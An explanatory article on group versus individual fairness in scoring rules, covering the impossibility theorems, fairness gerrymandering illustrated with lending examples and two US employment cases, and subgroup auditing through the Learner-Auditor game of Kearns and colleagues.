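# Group fairness and individual fairness: how group tests are gerrymandered and when both kinds of fairness can hold

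## What group fairness and individual fairness require

Banks, courts, employers and public agencies often make decisions about people using a formula, or a model trained on past cases, that turns what they know about a person into a score. The score settles or guides the decision. Researchers in educational testing wrote down formal tests of fairness for such rules in the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists took up the subject again in the 2010s. Most of the tests they use today belong to one of two families, and a rule can pass a test from one family and fail a test from the other. Group fairness requires certain statistics to be equal across groups, for instance that a rule approve men and women equally often, while individual fairness requires a rule to treat similar people similarly.

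A lender deciding whether to approve loans knows each applicant's income, existing debt and payment history. These are the applicant's *features*, written X. Each applicant also has a *protected attribute* A, a characteristic such as race or sex that defines the groups for a fairness test, here a and b. The *true outcome* Y is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. The lender cannot see Y in advance, so it uses X to compute a *score* R, its estimate of the chance of repayment, and approves everyone whose score exceeds a *threshold* t. The *decision* Ŷ is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The lender can also make a *randomized decision*, approving an applicant by lot with some probability, such as one half. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who would repay.

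Suppose this lender once lent to 30 applicants without screening them, so it knows how every loan turned out. Real lenders rarely have such data, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. The score takes only two values, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Score | Decision | Group a, repaid | Group a, defaulted | Group b, repaid | Group b, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
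| 0.8 | approve | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.2 | refuse | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | | 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The base rates differ: 9 of 15 people in group a repaid, or 60%, against 6 of 15 in group b, or 40%.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of group criteria. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) reduce them to three basic ones in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

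*Independence*, R ⊥ A, requires scores or decisions to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal approval rates, also called statistical parity or demographic parity. The lender approves 10 of 15 people in group a and 5 of 15 in group b, so its decisions fail independence. Independence is the only one of the three criteria that does not use the outcome Y. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, point out that reliable outcome data are often missing, and that legal frameworks rely on independence for this reason. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for example, calls for an equivalent check where an organisation uses profiling to select people for investigation.

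*Separation*, R ⊥ A | Y, requires R to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same true outcome. For decisions, this means equal error rates. Of those who repaid, the lender would have approved 8 of 9 in group a (89%) and 4 of 6 in group b (67%). These shares are the true positive rates (TPR). Of those who defaulted, it would have approved 2 of 6 in group a (33%) and 1 of 9 in group b (11%). These are the false positive rates (FPR). Both rates differ between the groups, so separation fails too.

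*Sufficiency*, Y ⊥ A | R, requires that among people with the same score or decision, the true outcome be equally frequent in every group. The lender passes this test because, in both groups, 80% of applicants who scored 0.8 repaid and 20% of those who scored 0.2 did.

We should expect this pattern from a lender who simply tries to predict well. Barocas and colleagues show that the best possible score always satisfies sufficiency, and that ordinary machine learning tends to come close without special effort if the features reveal group membership. Requiring a lender to satisfy sufficiency may therefore change very little.

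Suppose the lender wants equal approval rates. It can keep its rule for group a and, in group b, flip a coin to decide whether to approve each applicant who scored 0.2. This is a group-specific adjustment, because the same score leads to different treatment in the two groups. On average, five more people in group b get loans, and one of the five repays.

| | Threshold rule, group a | Threshold rule, group b | Coin-flip rule, group a | Coin-flip rule, group b |
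|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 67% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Approved, among those who repaid | 89% | 67% | 89% | 83% |
| Approved, among those who defaulted | 33% | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Repaid, among those approved | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

Independence now holds, at least on average. But approval no longer means the same thing in the two groups, and the group that had the lower false positive rate now has the higher one. Something similar happens with real credit scores. Barocas and colleagues used Federal Reserve statistics from 2003 on about 174,000 people to set thresholds that equalised acceptance across four racial groups. The false positive rate for Black borrowers was then more than three times the rate for Asian borrowers.

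### Where the group criteria conflict

A better adjustment would not have solved the lender's problem. Independence and sufficiency, for instance, cannot both hold when the groups' base rates differ. If each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups (sufficiency), and both groups have the same distribution of scores (independence), then their overall repayment rates must match.

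Independence and separation need one more condition. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. Under separation both groups share the same TPR and FPR, and Bargh and colleagues subtract one group's approval rate from the other's. Equal approval rates then require

(p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR) = 0.

Either the base rates are equal, or the lender approves defaulters and repayers at the same rate, in which case its decisions are independent of repayment. The argument relies on Y having only two values.

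For separation and sufficiency, the conflict follows from an identity in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Write PPV for the share of approved applicants who repay. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group a this gives 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.89 = 0.33, and for group b 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.11, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same TPR unless the lender never approves a defaulter.

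Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. The "positive" outcome here is the bad one, so a false positive harms the person instead of favouring them. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The tool's maker replied, also correctly, that defendants with that label were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Among the 6,150 defendants whose records Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a tool with equal predictive value was bound to have unequal error rates.

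Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had already proved a similar theorem for scores. They required scores to be calibrated in each group, so that 80% of the people who score 0.8 have the outcome. They also required the average score to be equal across groups, both among people with the outcome and among people without it. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. As violations of the conditions shrink towards zero, the data must approach one of those two cases.

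*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows exactly how large the violations must be in total when scores are calibrated over the population as a whole. Miscalibration between groups plus error imbalance between groups, each suitably weighted, equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it. The lender's score has a mean squared error of 0.16, and group a supplies 60% of the repayers and 40% of the defaulters. The "total unfairness budget" is therefore 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032, and since the score is calibrated in both groups, all of it is error imbalance. The weighting makes this total much smaller than the gaps in average scores. Repayers average 0.73 in group a and 0.60 in group b, and the gap among defaulters is the same size.

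A lender can trade one fairness violation for another, but it can reduce the total only by predicting better. When Elzayn and Goldin ran standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another, and also to increase the total because they reduced accuracy. The total is a signed sum, so unfairness to one group at one point can cancel unfairness to the other group elsewhere, and a low total doesn't show that the predictions are fair.

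Separation and sufficiency can thus both be partly satisfied. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett (2025) measure how far a rule departs from each. They show that when the features capture everything the protected attribute could add about the outcome, the best available combinations of the two form a convex curve, so giving up a little calibration may bring a comparatively large gain in equality of error rates. They also show, as older theorems had not, that no score can fully satisfy sufficiency if its features carry less information about group membership than the outcome does. This is an argument against trying to achieve fairness just by deleting the protected attribute.

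*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports earlier tests on 18 real datasets in which slightly loosening the criteria left many models approximately fair on measures that conflict in theory. How reassuring this is depends on how much inequality one considers slight. In experiments on three datasets, Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, found that training a model towards independence also brought it closer to separation, and vice versa, but training it towards either separation or sufficiency did not bring it closer to the other.

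A more radical way to avoid the conflict is to change the base rates themselves. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who adjust their behaviour to the decision rule. An institution first equalises error rates, then sets the rewards or penalties attached to its decisions so that both groups behave alike. Equal error rates and equal predictive value can then hold together, but the same decision may have different consequences depending on a person's group. The lender, for example, might charge approved borrowers different interest rates depending on their group, and many borrowers would not see that as an improvement.

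### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, began from a complaint about independence: a rule can satisfy it and still be, from the point of view of an individual, blatantly unfair. Their alternative needs two measures of distance. The *similarity metric* d(x, y) states how far apart two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for people the rule should treat identically to 1 for people with nothing relevant in common. The other distance, D, compares treatments. A rule M assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over decisions, and the rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

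D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Two people's treatment may differ by no more than the people themselves do. D can be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each decision. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the difference between the two people's chances of approval.

Choosing d is hard. This example uses the difference between two applicants' scores as d and applies the coin-flip rule. Two applicants in group b who score 0.8 and 0.2 are 0.6 apart. Their chances of approval are 1 and 0.5, a difference of 0.5, so the pair passes. Two applicants from different groups who both score 0.2 are 0 apart, but the one in group b has a 0.5 chance of a loan and the other has no chance. This pair fails because of the adjustment that equalised the approval rates.

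The original threshold rule treated those two low scorers identically, but it fails on the first pair because their approval probabilities differ by 1 and the applicants are only 0.6 apart. Any rule that approves some applicants and refuses others without randomness has this problem, since the probability jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere, so Dwork and colleagues use probabilities instead. They also note that a rule giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, even if it is useless to the lender. They therefore have the lender minimise its expected loss subject to the condition, a problem that standard linear programming can solve.

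A looser version, *(ε, δ)-individual fairness*, is also common. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes rules of this kind, under which people within a small distance ε of each other must receive results within a small distance δ of each other. There is no limit on pairs further apart than ε. If ε and δ were both 0.1, the lender's threshold rule would pass, because nobody in the table scores close to the threshold. It would fail if the table also included one applicant at 0.49 and another at 0.51.

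When A, Y and Ŷ each have two values, whether a rule meets any of the three group criteria depends only on eight numbers, the shares of people with each combination of values. Swapping the decisions of an approved and a refused repayer in group b, even arbitrarily, changes none of these shares. Because such swaps don't affect the criteria, a rule can satisfy a criterion on a few named groups, such as races and sexes, while violating it on subgroups within them, such as the women of one race. This is called fairness gerrymandering. Adding more group criteria helps, but according to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), no finite checklist of them can certify a rule as fair, because the groups may still differ in some respect the list leaves out.

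Individual fairness compares pairs of applicants instead of group totals, and 30 applicants make 435 pairs. It requires only d, not A or Y. But it also misses some disparities. Suppose the lender approves each applicant with probability equal to their score, 0.8 or 0.2. All 435 pairs pass, yet the lender approves, on average, 60% of group a and 40% of group b.

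## How a rule passes every group test while treating individuals unfairly

The best-known example of fairness gerrymandering comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), which describes a population where race and sex each have two values and every combination is equally common. In a version with 100 people in each combination, 50 of each 100 have the good outcome, such as repaying a loan. The rule accepts all black men and all white women, and nobody else.

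| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Black women | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| White men | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| White women | 50 | 50 | 100 |

This rule passes all three group tests when checked by race. It accepts 100 of the 200 black people and 100 of the 200 white people, so independence holds. It accepts 50 of the 100 black people with the good outcome (all men) and 50 of the 100 white people with the good outcome (all women). The same is true of people with the bad outcome, so separation holds. In both races, half of the accepted people and half of the rejected people have the good outcome, so sufficiency holds. A check by sex gives the same figures. Yet the rule rejects every black woman and accepts every white woman, whatever their records.

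An auditor who looked at the four combinations separately would see acceptance rates and true positive rates of either 100% or 0%. Sufficiency would still hold, because half of the accepted black men and half of the accepted white women have the good outcome, and the two rejected combinations also have the same rate of good outcomes as each other. An auditor who tested only for sufficiency would therefore miss the problem even after dividing people by both race and sex.

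A little algebra shows how much freedom the two checks leave. Write BM, BW, WM and WW for the acceptance rates of black men, black women, white men and white women. When the four combinations are the same size, equal acceptance by race and by sex means

BM + BW = WM + WW and BM + WM = BW + WW.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives BW = WM, so BM = WW. Black women must have the same rate as white men, and black men the same rate as white women, but these two rates can differ by any amount. Kearns and colleagues chose the extreme case of 0 and 1, but a rule with rates of 45% and 55% would also pass.

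The algebra also implies that a rule cannot pass exactly while harming black women alone, since white men would have to do equally badly. This is a limited safeguard in practice, because auditors rarely require exact equality and a small subgroup has little effect on the totals. Suppose there are 100 black applicants and 200 female applicants, with 10 black women counted in both groups, and a rule rejects all the black women and accepts half of everyone else. The acceptance rate is then 45% for black applicants against 50% for white ones, and 47.5% for women against 50% for men, and many auditors would tolerate gaps of that size.

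### Swapping decisions within a group

The rule in the example does not depend on outcomes, and a lender that used it would do no better than by drawing lots. Useful rules can also pass every group test while treating individuals unfairly.

Swapping the decisions or scores of two people who are in the same group and have the same outcome doesn't affect any of the three group criteria, no matter how many such swaps there are.

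Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 50 in each group would repay. In each group, it approves 40 of the repayers and 10 of the defaulters. Both groups then have a 50% approval rate, an 80% true positive rate and a 20% false positive rate, and 80% of the approved applicants in each group repay. The rule is fairly accurate and satisfies independence, separation and sufficiency. In group a, the ten refused repayers have nothing obvious in common. In group b, they all live in one district, where the lender refuses every applicant from the group, ten repayers and ten defaulters.

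| | Group a | Group b, in the district | Group b, elsewhere | Group b, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 40 of 50 | 0 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 50 |
| Defaulters approved | 10 of 50 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 40 | 10 of 50 |

The group criteria use only the first and last columns, which are identical. There are about 10²⁰ ways to choose 40 of the 50 repayers and 10 of the 50 defaulters in group b, and all of them give the same test results.

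Any rule that makes mistakes will refuse some repayers. Kearns and colleagues note that one could accuse any imperfect rule of being unfair to the set of people it got wrong, and they conclude that nobody can sensibly demand equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup. The district is different because we can describe it without first knowing whom the lender misjudged, and because half of the applicants there would repay, just as in the rest of the group.

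A test of individual fairness can detect the problem if its similarity metric leaves out people's addresses. A refused applicant in the district may have the same income, debts and payment history as an approved applicant across the road. The metric then puts the distance between them at 0, while their probabilities of getting a loan differ by 1. If the metric treats addresses as relevant to credit, the pair may pass the test.

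A real lender does not know in advance who will repay, so it could not arrange the table above with any precision, but it doesn't need to. When several applicants from the same group have the same score and the lender has money for only some of them, it can choose by district instead of by lot. If district doesn't predict repayment among those applicants, the expected counts are the same either way.

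### What limits the swapping argument

The argument works only if two people in the same group with the same outcome can receive different decisions. A perfect predictor leaves no such pairs, since it approves every repayer and refuses every defaulter. A rule's accuracy limits how many deserving people it can shut out while its group statistics stay the same. If a lender approves 80% of the repayers in a group, a subgroup it refuses entirely can contain at most 20% of them. If it approves 99%, that subgroup can contain at most 1%. The rule that accepted only black men and white women could shut out half of the deserving people of each race because its true positive rate was 50%.

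Better prediction would therefore help, but independence limits how accurate a lender's decisions can be when groups repay at different rates. A perfect predictor approves exactly the people who would repay. If that is 60% of group a and 40% of group b, its approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, which violates independence. To approve 60% of both groups, the lender has to approve at least 20 defaulters for every 100 people in group b. None of the three criteria depends on which 20 of the 60 defaulters it picks.

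A few rules satisfy independence here and leave nothing to swap, but none has much merit. The lender could approve everyone, or no one. Because these two base rates happen to add up to 100%, it could also approve all the repayers in group a and all the defaulters in group b.

An auditor can also add information to the test. *Classification* describes a criterion that requires equal acceptance rates across groups among people who share a further characteristic W, such as education level. If W is the district, the lender in the example fails, provided some approved members of group a live there too. But the auditor has to think of the right W, and the wrong one can hide discrimination. An employer might demand far more education than a job needs because it knows that one group has less. A test that compares only people with the same education would not detect this.

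### The objections of Dwork and colleagues to independence

Dwork and colleagues supported their complaint about independence with three examples, the first of which they call "reduced utility". In a minority culture, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population the reverse is true. An organisation that wants talented people but is unaware of this difference recruits from economics at equal rates from both groups. It gets the strongest students from the majority and weaker ones from the minority. The organisation meant no harm, but it made this mistake because it ignored group membership.

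In the "self-fulfilling prophecy", an organisation deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that their poor results will justify discrimination later. Dwork and colleagues admit that this is senseless, but independence does not rule it out. They also describe a milder variant that apparently does happen. Some firms, knowing that auditors count how many minority candidates they interview, invite enough of them but take less care to find the strongest ones.

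An innocent explanation in *Classification* is that a company that has mostly hired from one group may be better at judging that group's members, or have more data about them. The chapter also compares this with the "glass cliff", a pattern in which firms are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executive when business is going badly, and then tend to replace them with white men when results are poor.

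These two objections count against using independence alone more than against group tests in general. Suppose a company hires carefully in group a, taking 40 of 50 qualified candidates and 10 of 50 unqualified ones. In group b, which has the same mix of candidates, it hires 50 at random, about 25 of them qualified. Independence holds because the company hires half of each group. But the true positive rate and the share of hires who are qualified are both 80% in group a and about 50% in group b, so the company fails both separation and sufficiency. These two tests would also detect the problem in the case of the minority students who went into finance, if the organisation had a good measure of talent. The measure has to be good because a test that relied on a poor one, such as an executive's results at a failing firm, could make the new chief executive look like the cause of the failure.

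"Subset targeting" is more damaging. A rule can treat two groups equally overall while treating their subsets unequally, and Dwork and colleagues show how an advertiser could exploit this. The advertiser shows an ad to members of a minority who are likely to want the product and to members of the majority who almost certainly don't. Both groups see the ad at the same rate, so the rule passes the group test, but nearly everyone who clicks belongs to the minority, and the advertiser can therefore infer a person's group from a click.

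Another of their examples concerns people with HIV. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 HIV-positive people have AIDS. A company assigns those 50 to a category, along with 5% of HIV-negative people. HIV-positive and HIV-negative people are then equally likely to be in the category, so independence holds. The company can now exclude every person with AIDS by refusing to deal with anyone in the category, and it loses only 5% of its HIV-negative customers.

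Adding separation and sufficiency doesn't solve this problem, because the swapping argument applies equally to them. Räz's *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) credits this point to the earlier *Group Fairness* (Räz, 2021), which also finds the general case against independence "rather weak". If subset targeting is a reason to reject independence, it is also a reason to reject the other two criteria. The 2023 paper also proves that individual fairness has gaps of its own, which someone can exploit to treat one group worse than another.

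### Intended and accidental gerrymandering

Räz also offers what may be the first general definition of gerrymandering. Someone changes the scores so that one fairness measure stays the same while a second changes more for one group than for another. The difference between the two groups' changes is the degree of gerrymandering, and how serious it is depends on the context. The definition doesn't depend on motive, but Räz calls a case malignant if someone chose the change to affect the second measure, and non-malignant if the effect was unintended.

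The appendix to Dwork and colleagues' paper lists abuses, most of them malicious. One is redlining, in which lenders refuse or limit services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. The lending example applies the same practice to one district but spares the rest of the group. A stranger abuse is "reverse tokenism", in which a bank that expects complaints from a minority also rejects one excellent applicant from the majority, so that it can point to that person whenever someone alleges discrimination. A single rejection hardly changes the majority's approval rate.

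People who build models probably worry more often about accidental violations than deliberate ones. Kearns and colleagues found that standard machine learning methods, applied to real datasets, produced violations like the one in their toy example, though nobody had designed the models to do so. The algebra of the four acceptance rates suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a lender trains a model to be as accurate as possible while approving equal shares of each race and each sex. The constraints force black women's rate to equal white men's, and black men's to equal white women's, but training can put a gap of any size between the two pairs if that improves accuracy.

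An auditor cannot tell from test results alone which kind of case this is. *Classification* points out that criteria that depend only on the distribution of groups, scores and outcomes cannot in general reveal what caused a disparity. An official who dislikes one district and a model that has learned to avoid it can refuse the same applicants and produce identical test results. The auditor would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as documents or the history of the model's design.

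### Two American employment cases

American courts dealt with versions of this problem long before computer scientists did. In the 1970s Emma DeGraffenreid and other black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its assembly plant in St. Louis. The company laid off its newest workers first. Before 1970 it had employed only one black woman, a janitor, according to the appeal court's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, so black women had little seniority to protect them.

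In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the women wanted the court to consider discrimination against black women in particular. The district judge, Wangelin, rejected that combined claim. The Women's History Network quotes the passage in which the court worried that new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination" would open "the hackneyed Pandora's box". According to the Network, the women would have had a case if they could have shown discrimination against them as black people or as women, but they could not, because the court saw no discrimination against black men or white women. The court in effect checked race and sex separately, the procedure that fails in the example with four combinations.

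The concern about permutations is partly valid. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide a population into 1,024 combinations, and researchers have since had to develop algorithms to search so many. But a court can recognise black women as a group without recognising all 1,024 combinations. The appeal court upheld part of the judgment, for reasons the district court had not addressed, and sent the rest back. It also noted that General Motors had conceded keeping women out of assembly-line work, except in certain areas, until May 1970, so the company's treatment of women in general was open to question.

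In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a different kind of cancellation, between two stages of one procedure. Winnie Teal and three other black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the job they had to pass a written test, which they failed. They sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, arguing that the test excluded black candidates disproportionately and was unrelated to the job. More than a year after they sued, and about a month before the trial, the state made its promotions from the list of people who had passed.

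| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 42.3% | 17.0% |

Black candidates passed at about 68% of the rate of white candidates, even though Connecticut had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the gap. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. But black candidates were ultimately promoted at a much higher rate than white candidates, and Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

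The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII mainly protects the individual employee, and that treating some members of a group well does not permit an employer to discriminate against others. The 22 black candidates who failed the test gained nothing from the promotion of 11 others. Brennan cited an earlier case in which a company refused to hire women with preschool children. Women made up 75% to 80% of the people it hired for the position, but the Court had still held that the rule violated the law unless the company could show that the job required it. Connecticut could also still win if it proved that its test measured skills a supervisor needs.

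Justice Powell, dissenting, accepted that the law aims to protect individuals. But these plaintiffs relied on *disparate impact*, a legal theory under which a neutral-looking practice is unlawful if it excludes a group disproportionately and the employer cannot justify it. They had not tried to prove that anyone intended to discriminate against them. Powell argued that because the plaintiffs had used group figures to make their case, they could not stop the employer from using group figures in its defense.

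Powell had a point about the method of proof, which relied on group pass rates. Four white employees had joined the suit, but only under a state law that required promotion tests to be related to the job. An irrelevant test was just as arbitrary for them, but they had no federal claim of this kind because white candidates had passed at a high rate. If both groups had passed at the same rate, the black plaintiffs would have had no such claim either. *Teal* therefore does not require employers to treat similar people similarly. It lets an individual challenge a barrier even when the final result is balanced, but only if the barrier itself has unequal effects on groups.

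Powell also saw that an employer could get around the ruling by counting the test result as one factor in a single overall decision instead of using the test as a separate hurdle. Only the final rates would then matter, and Connecticut could have promoted six or seven of the 48 black candidates instead of 11 and still matched the white rate. A model that combines all its data on an applicant into one score works the same way, and on Powell's reasoning an applicant it rejects would have no separate test to challenge.

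## Searching for disadvantaged subgroups

An auditor who compares races and sexes separately can miss a rule that rejects every black woman. One who compares every combination of race and sex can still miss a rule that rejects only black women over 60. Checking more subgroups can reveal such rules, and tests of real systems suggest that it is worthwhile. *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) describes a study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-recognition software from three companies. Error rates ran from 20.8% to 34.7% for women with dark skin, but were at most 12% for men with dark skin, 7.1% for women with light skin and 0.3% for men with light skin.

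### The steps of an audit

Kearns and colleagues proposed *subgroup fairness*, which applies a group requirement to a very large family of subgroups. An audit for it has five steps.

1. Choose the protected attributes, such as race, sex, age and disability. The auditor doesn't need to see the other features, which a credit-scoring company may want to keep secret.
2. Choose the family of subgroups. One option is all *conjunctions*, such as "women over 60" or "disabled black men". Ten yes-or-no attributes give about 59,000 of these if a description may leave some attributes out. Another option is *linear thresholds*, which give each attribute a weight, add up the weights and include everyone whose total exceeds a cutoff. These handle numerical attributes well, but the resulting subgroups can be hard to describe in words.
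3. Choose the statistic. Without outcome data, the auditor can compare approval rates. An auditor who knows who repaid can compare error rates instead.
4. Search the family for the subgroup with the largest violation.
5. Test that subgroup again on data that played no part in the search.

The last step is necessary because a wide search always turns up coincidences. Suppose a lender decides every application by tossing a fair coin, and an auditor looks at 1,000 subgroups of 30 people each. On average, two or three of those subgroups will have seven or fewer approvals by chance, which is a rate below 25%. On fresh data, their rates would mostly return to around 50%, while a real disparity would persist.

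### Why the definition includes size

Kearns and colleagues measure a violation by multiplying a subgroup's size by its disparity. A rule is fair at tolerance γ if, for every subgroup g in the family,

(share of people who are in g) × |approval rate in g − overall approval rate| ≤ γ.

For false positive rates, the first factor becomes the share of people who are in g and have the negative outcome, and the second compares false positive rates. In this example, a lender approves 500 of its 1,000 applicants, and γ is 0.01. Here are four subgroups of those applicants.

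| Subgroup | Share of applicants | Approval rate | Size × disparity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people, 180 approved | 40% | 45% | 0.020 | fails |
| 100 people, 30 approved | 10% | 30% | 0.020 | fails |
| 30 people, 6 approved | 3% | 20% | 0.009 | passes |
| 20 people, none approved | 2% | 0% | 0.010 | passes |

The measure includes size because disparities in small subgroups are hard to estimate. The approval rate in a sample of m people has a standard error of up to 0.5/√m, which is 9 percentage points for a subgroup of 30. With thousands of small subgroups, some of the errors will be very large. Multiplying by size shrinks the error along with the disparity. In a sample of 1,000 applicants, the standard error of the weighted disparity is about 0.003 for a subgroup of 30 and at most about 0.016 for any subgroup. The amount of data an auditor needs then grows roughly in proportion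 to the number of attributes, even though the number of subgroups grows exponentially.

The rule gives small subgroups less protection. This lender could refuse every member of any subgroup that makes up 2% of applicants or less. At the same γ, an employer that hires only 10% of applicants could shut out a subgroup as large as 10% of all applicants, because a subgroup it never hires from has a disparity of only 0.1. Anyone who sets γ should therefore work out the largest subgroup that the rule would allow to be excluded completely.

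### Searching as a prediction problem

Checking subgroups one at a time soon becomes impractical, since 30 yes-or-no attributes give more than a billion combinations. Kearns and colleagues showed that the auditor can treat the search as a prediction problem instead.

Suppose the auditor tries to guess the lender's decisions from protected attributes alone. The lender approves half of all applicants, so guessing "approved" every time is right 50% of the time. If the auditor instead guesses "refused" for the 100 people in the table's second row and "approved" for the other 900, 70 guesses are correct in the subgroup and 470 outside it, or 54% in total. The gain of 4 points is twice the subgroup's weighted disparity of 0.02. There would have been no gain if the lender had approved half of the subgroup. Finding a subgroup with a large weighted disparity is therefore equivalent to finding a description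 that helps to predict the decisions.

Computer scientists call this kind of prediction *weak agnostic learning*. If some description in the family beats guessing by a certain margin, the learner must find one that beats guessing by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that no description has to fit perfectly. Kearns and colleagues proved that, for rules that approve half of all people, an efficient auditing method can be converted into an efficient weak agnostic learner and vice versa, with some loss in the margin.

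Auditing is hard in theory because agnostic learning is hard. Under standard assumptions about what computers can solve quickly, no algorithm can audit every possible dataset in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), even for subgroups defined by conjunctions or linear thresholds. But this result concerns the worst possible datasets, and ordinary methods such as regression and boosting often predict well on real ones. The equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each dataset separately, so a method that can predict a particular lender's decisions can also find the subgroups that lender disadvantages.

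Anyone can confirm a subgroup's disparity by counting, but when a search finds none, the auditor has no guarantee that it didn't miss one. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, show that this is a practical problem. They searched Californian census data with an exact solver, a program that can prove it has found the best answer if it has enough time. It did so for subgroups defined by conjunctions. It ran out of time for subgroups defined by linear thresholds, but still consistently found worse disparities than the software of Kearns and colleagues, sometimes within five minutes. An auditor using that software might declare a rule fair when a better search could prove it unfair.

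Němeček and colleagues also proved that the worst subgroup by the size-weighted measure is the one whose share of approved applicants differs most from its share of refused applicants. The 100 people in the second row, for example, make up 6% of approved applicants and 14% of refused ones. An organisation can calculate this difference from its lists of approved and refused applicants, and it may be easier to explain to a board or a court than size multiplied by disparity.

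### The game between Learner and Auditor

Correcting a rule for one disadvantaged subgroup may create a disparity in another. Kearns and colleagues address this with a game between two programs. The Learner trains *classifiers*, models that make yes-or-no predictions, and the Auditor looks for subgroups with unequal error rates. The version in their experiments equalises false positive rates.

1. The Learner starts with an initial classifier, for example one trained only for accuracy.
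2. The Auditor looks at the average behaviour of all the classifiers so far and finds the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap. If the gap exceeds γ, the Auditor attaches a penalty to it.
3. The Learner trains a new classifier to minimise its errors plus the average of the penalties so far. A false positive now costs more than usual in a subgroup that has had too many, and less in one that has had too few.
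4. The programs repeat steps 2 and 3, often thousands of times. The final rule picks one of the classifiers at random for each decision.

This is a zero-sum game, because the Learner tries to minimize the total of errors and penalties and the Auditor tries to maximize it. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its strategy, and the resulting mixture of classifiers is about as accurate as any that satisfies the tolerance. The Learner always has a fair rule available, because treating everyone alike produces no gaps. Kearns and colleagues proved that a more elaborate version of the game gets close to equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds if each program solves its own problem perfectly. Real programs solve these problems imperfectly, so experiments were needed to find out whether the game works in practice.

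Kearns and colleagues first tried it on "Communities and Crime", a dataset of 1,994 American communities from the 1990s. The task was to predict which were among the 30% with the most violent crime. The Learner used 122 features and the Auditor used 18 protected ones, mostly about race, such as the percentage of residents in each racial group. A model that always predicts low crime is wrong 30% of the time. The game produced a range of rules, from an error of about 12% with an unfairness of 0.025 to an error of about 21% with no unfairness. Most runs had stabilized after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds.

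In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) extended the test to four datasets. On the crime data, unfairness fell from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while error rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup whose low-crime members make up 10% of all communities, the gap in false positive rates could therefore shrink from 26 percentage points to under 5.

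The study also tested whether equal error rates on each attribute separately would be enough to prevent subgroup unfairness. They nearly were on a law school dataset. On the other three datasets, rules that met this weaker requirement had considerably more subgroup unfairness than rules from the game.

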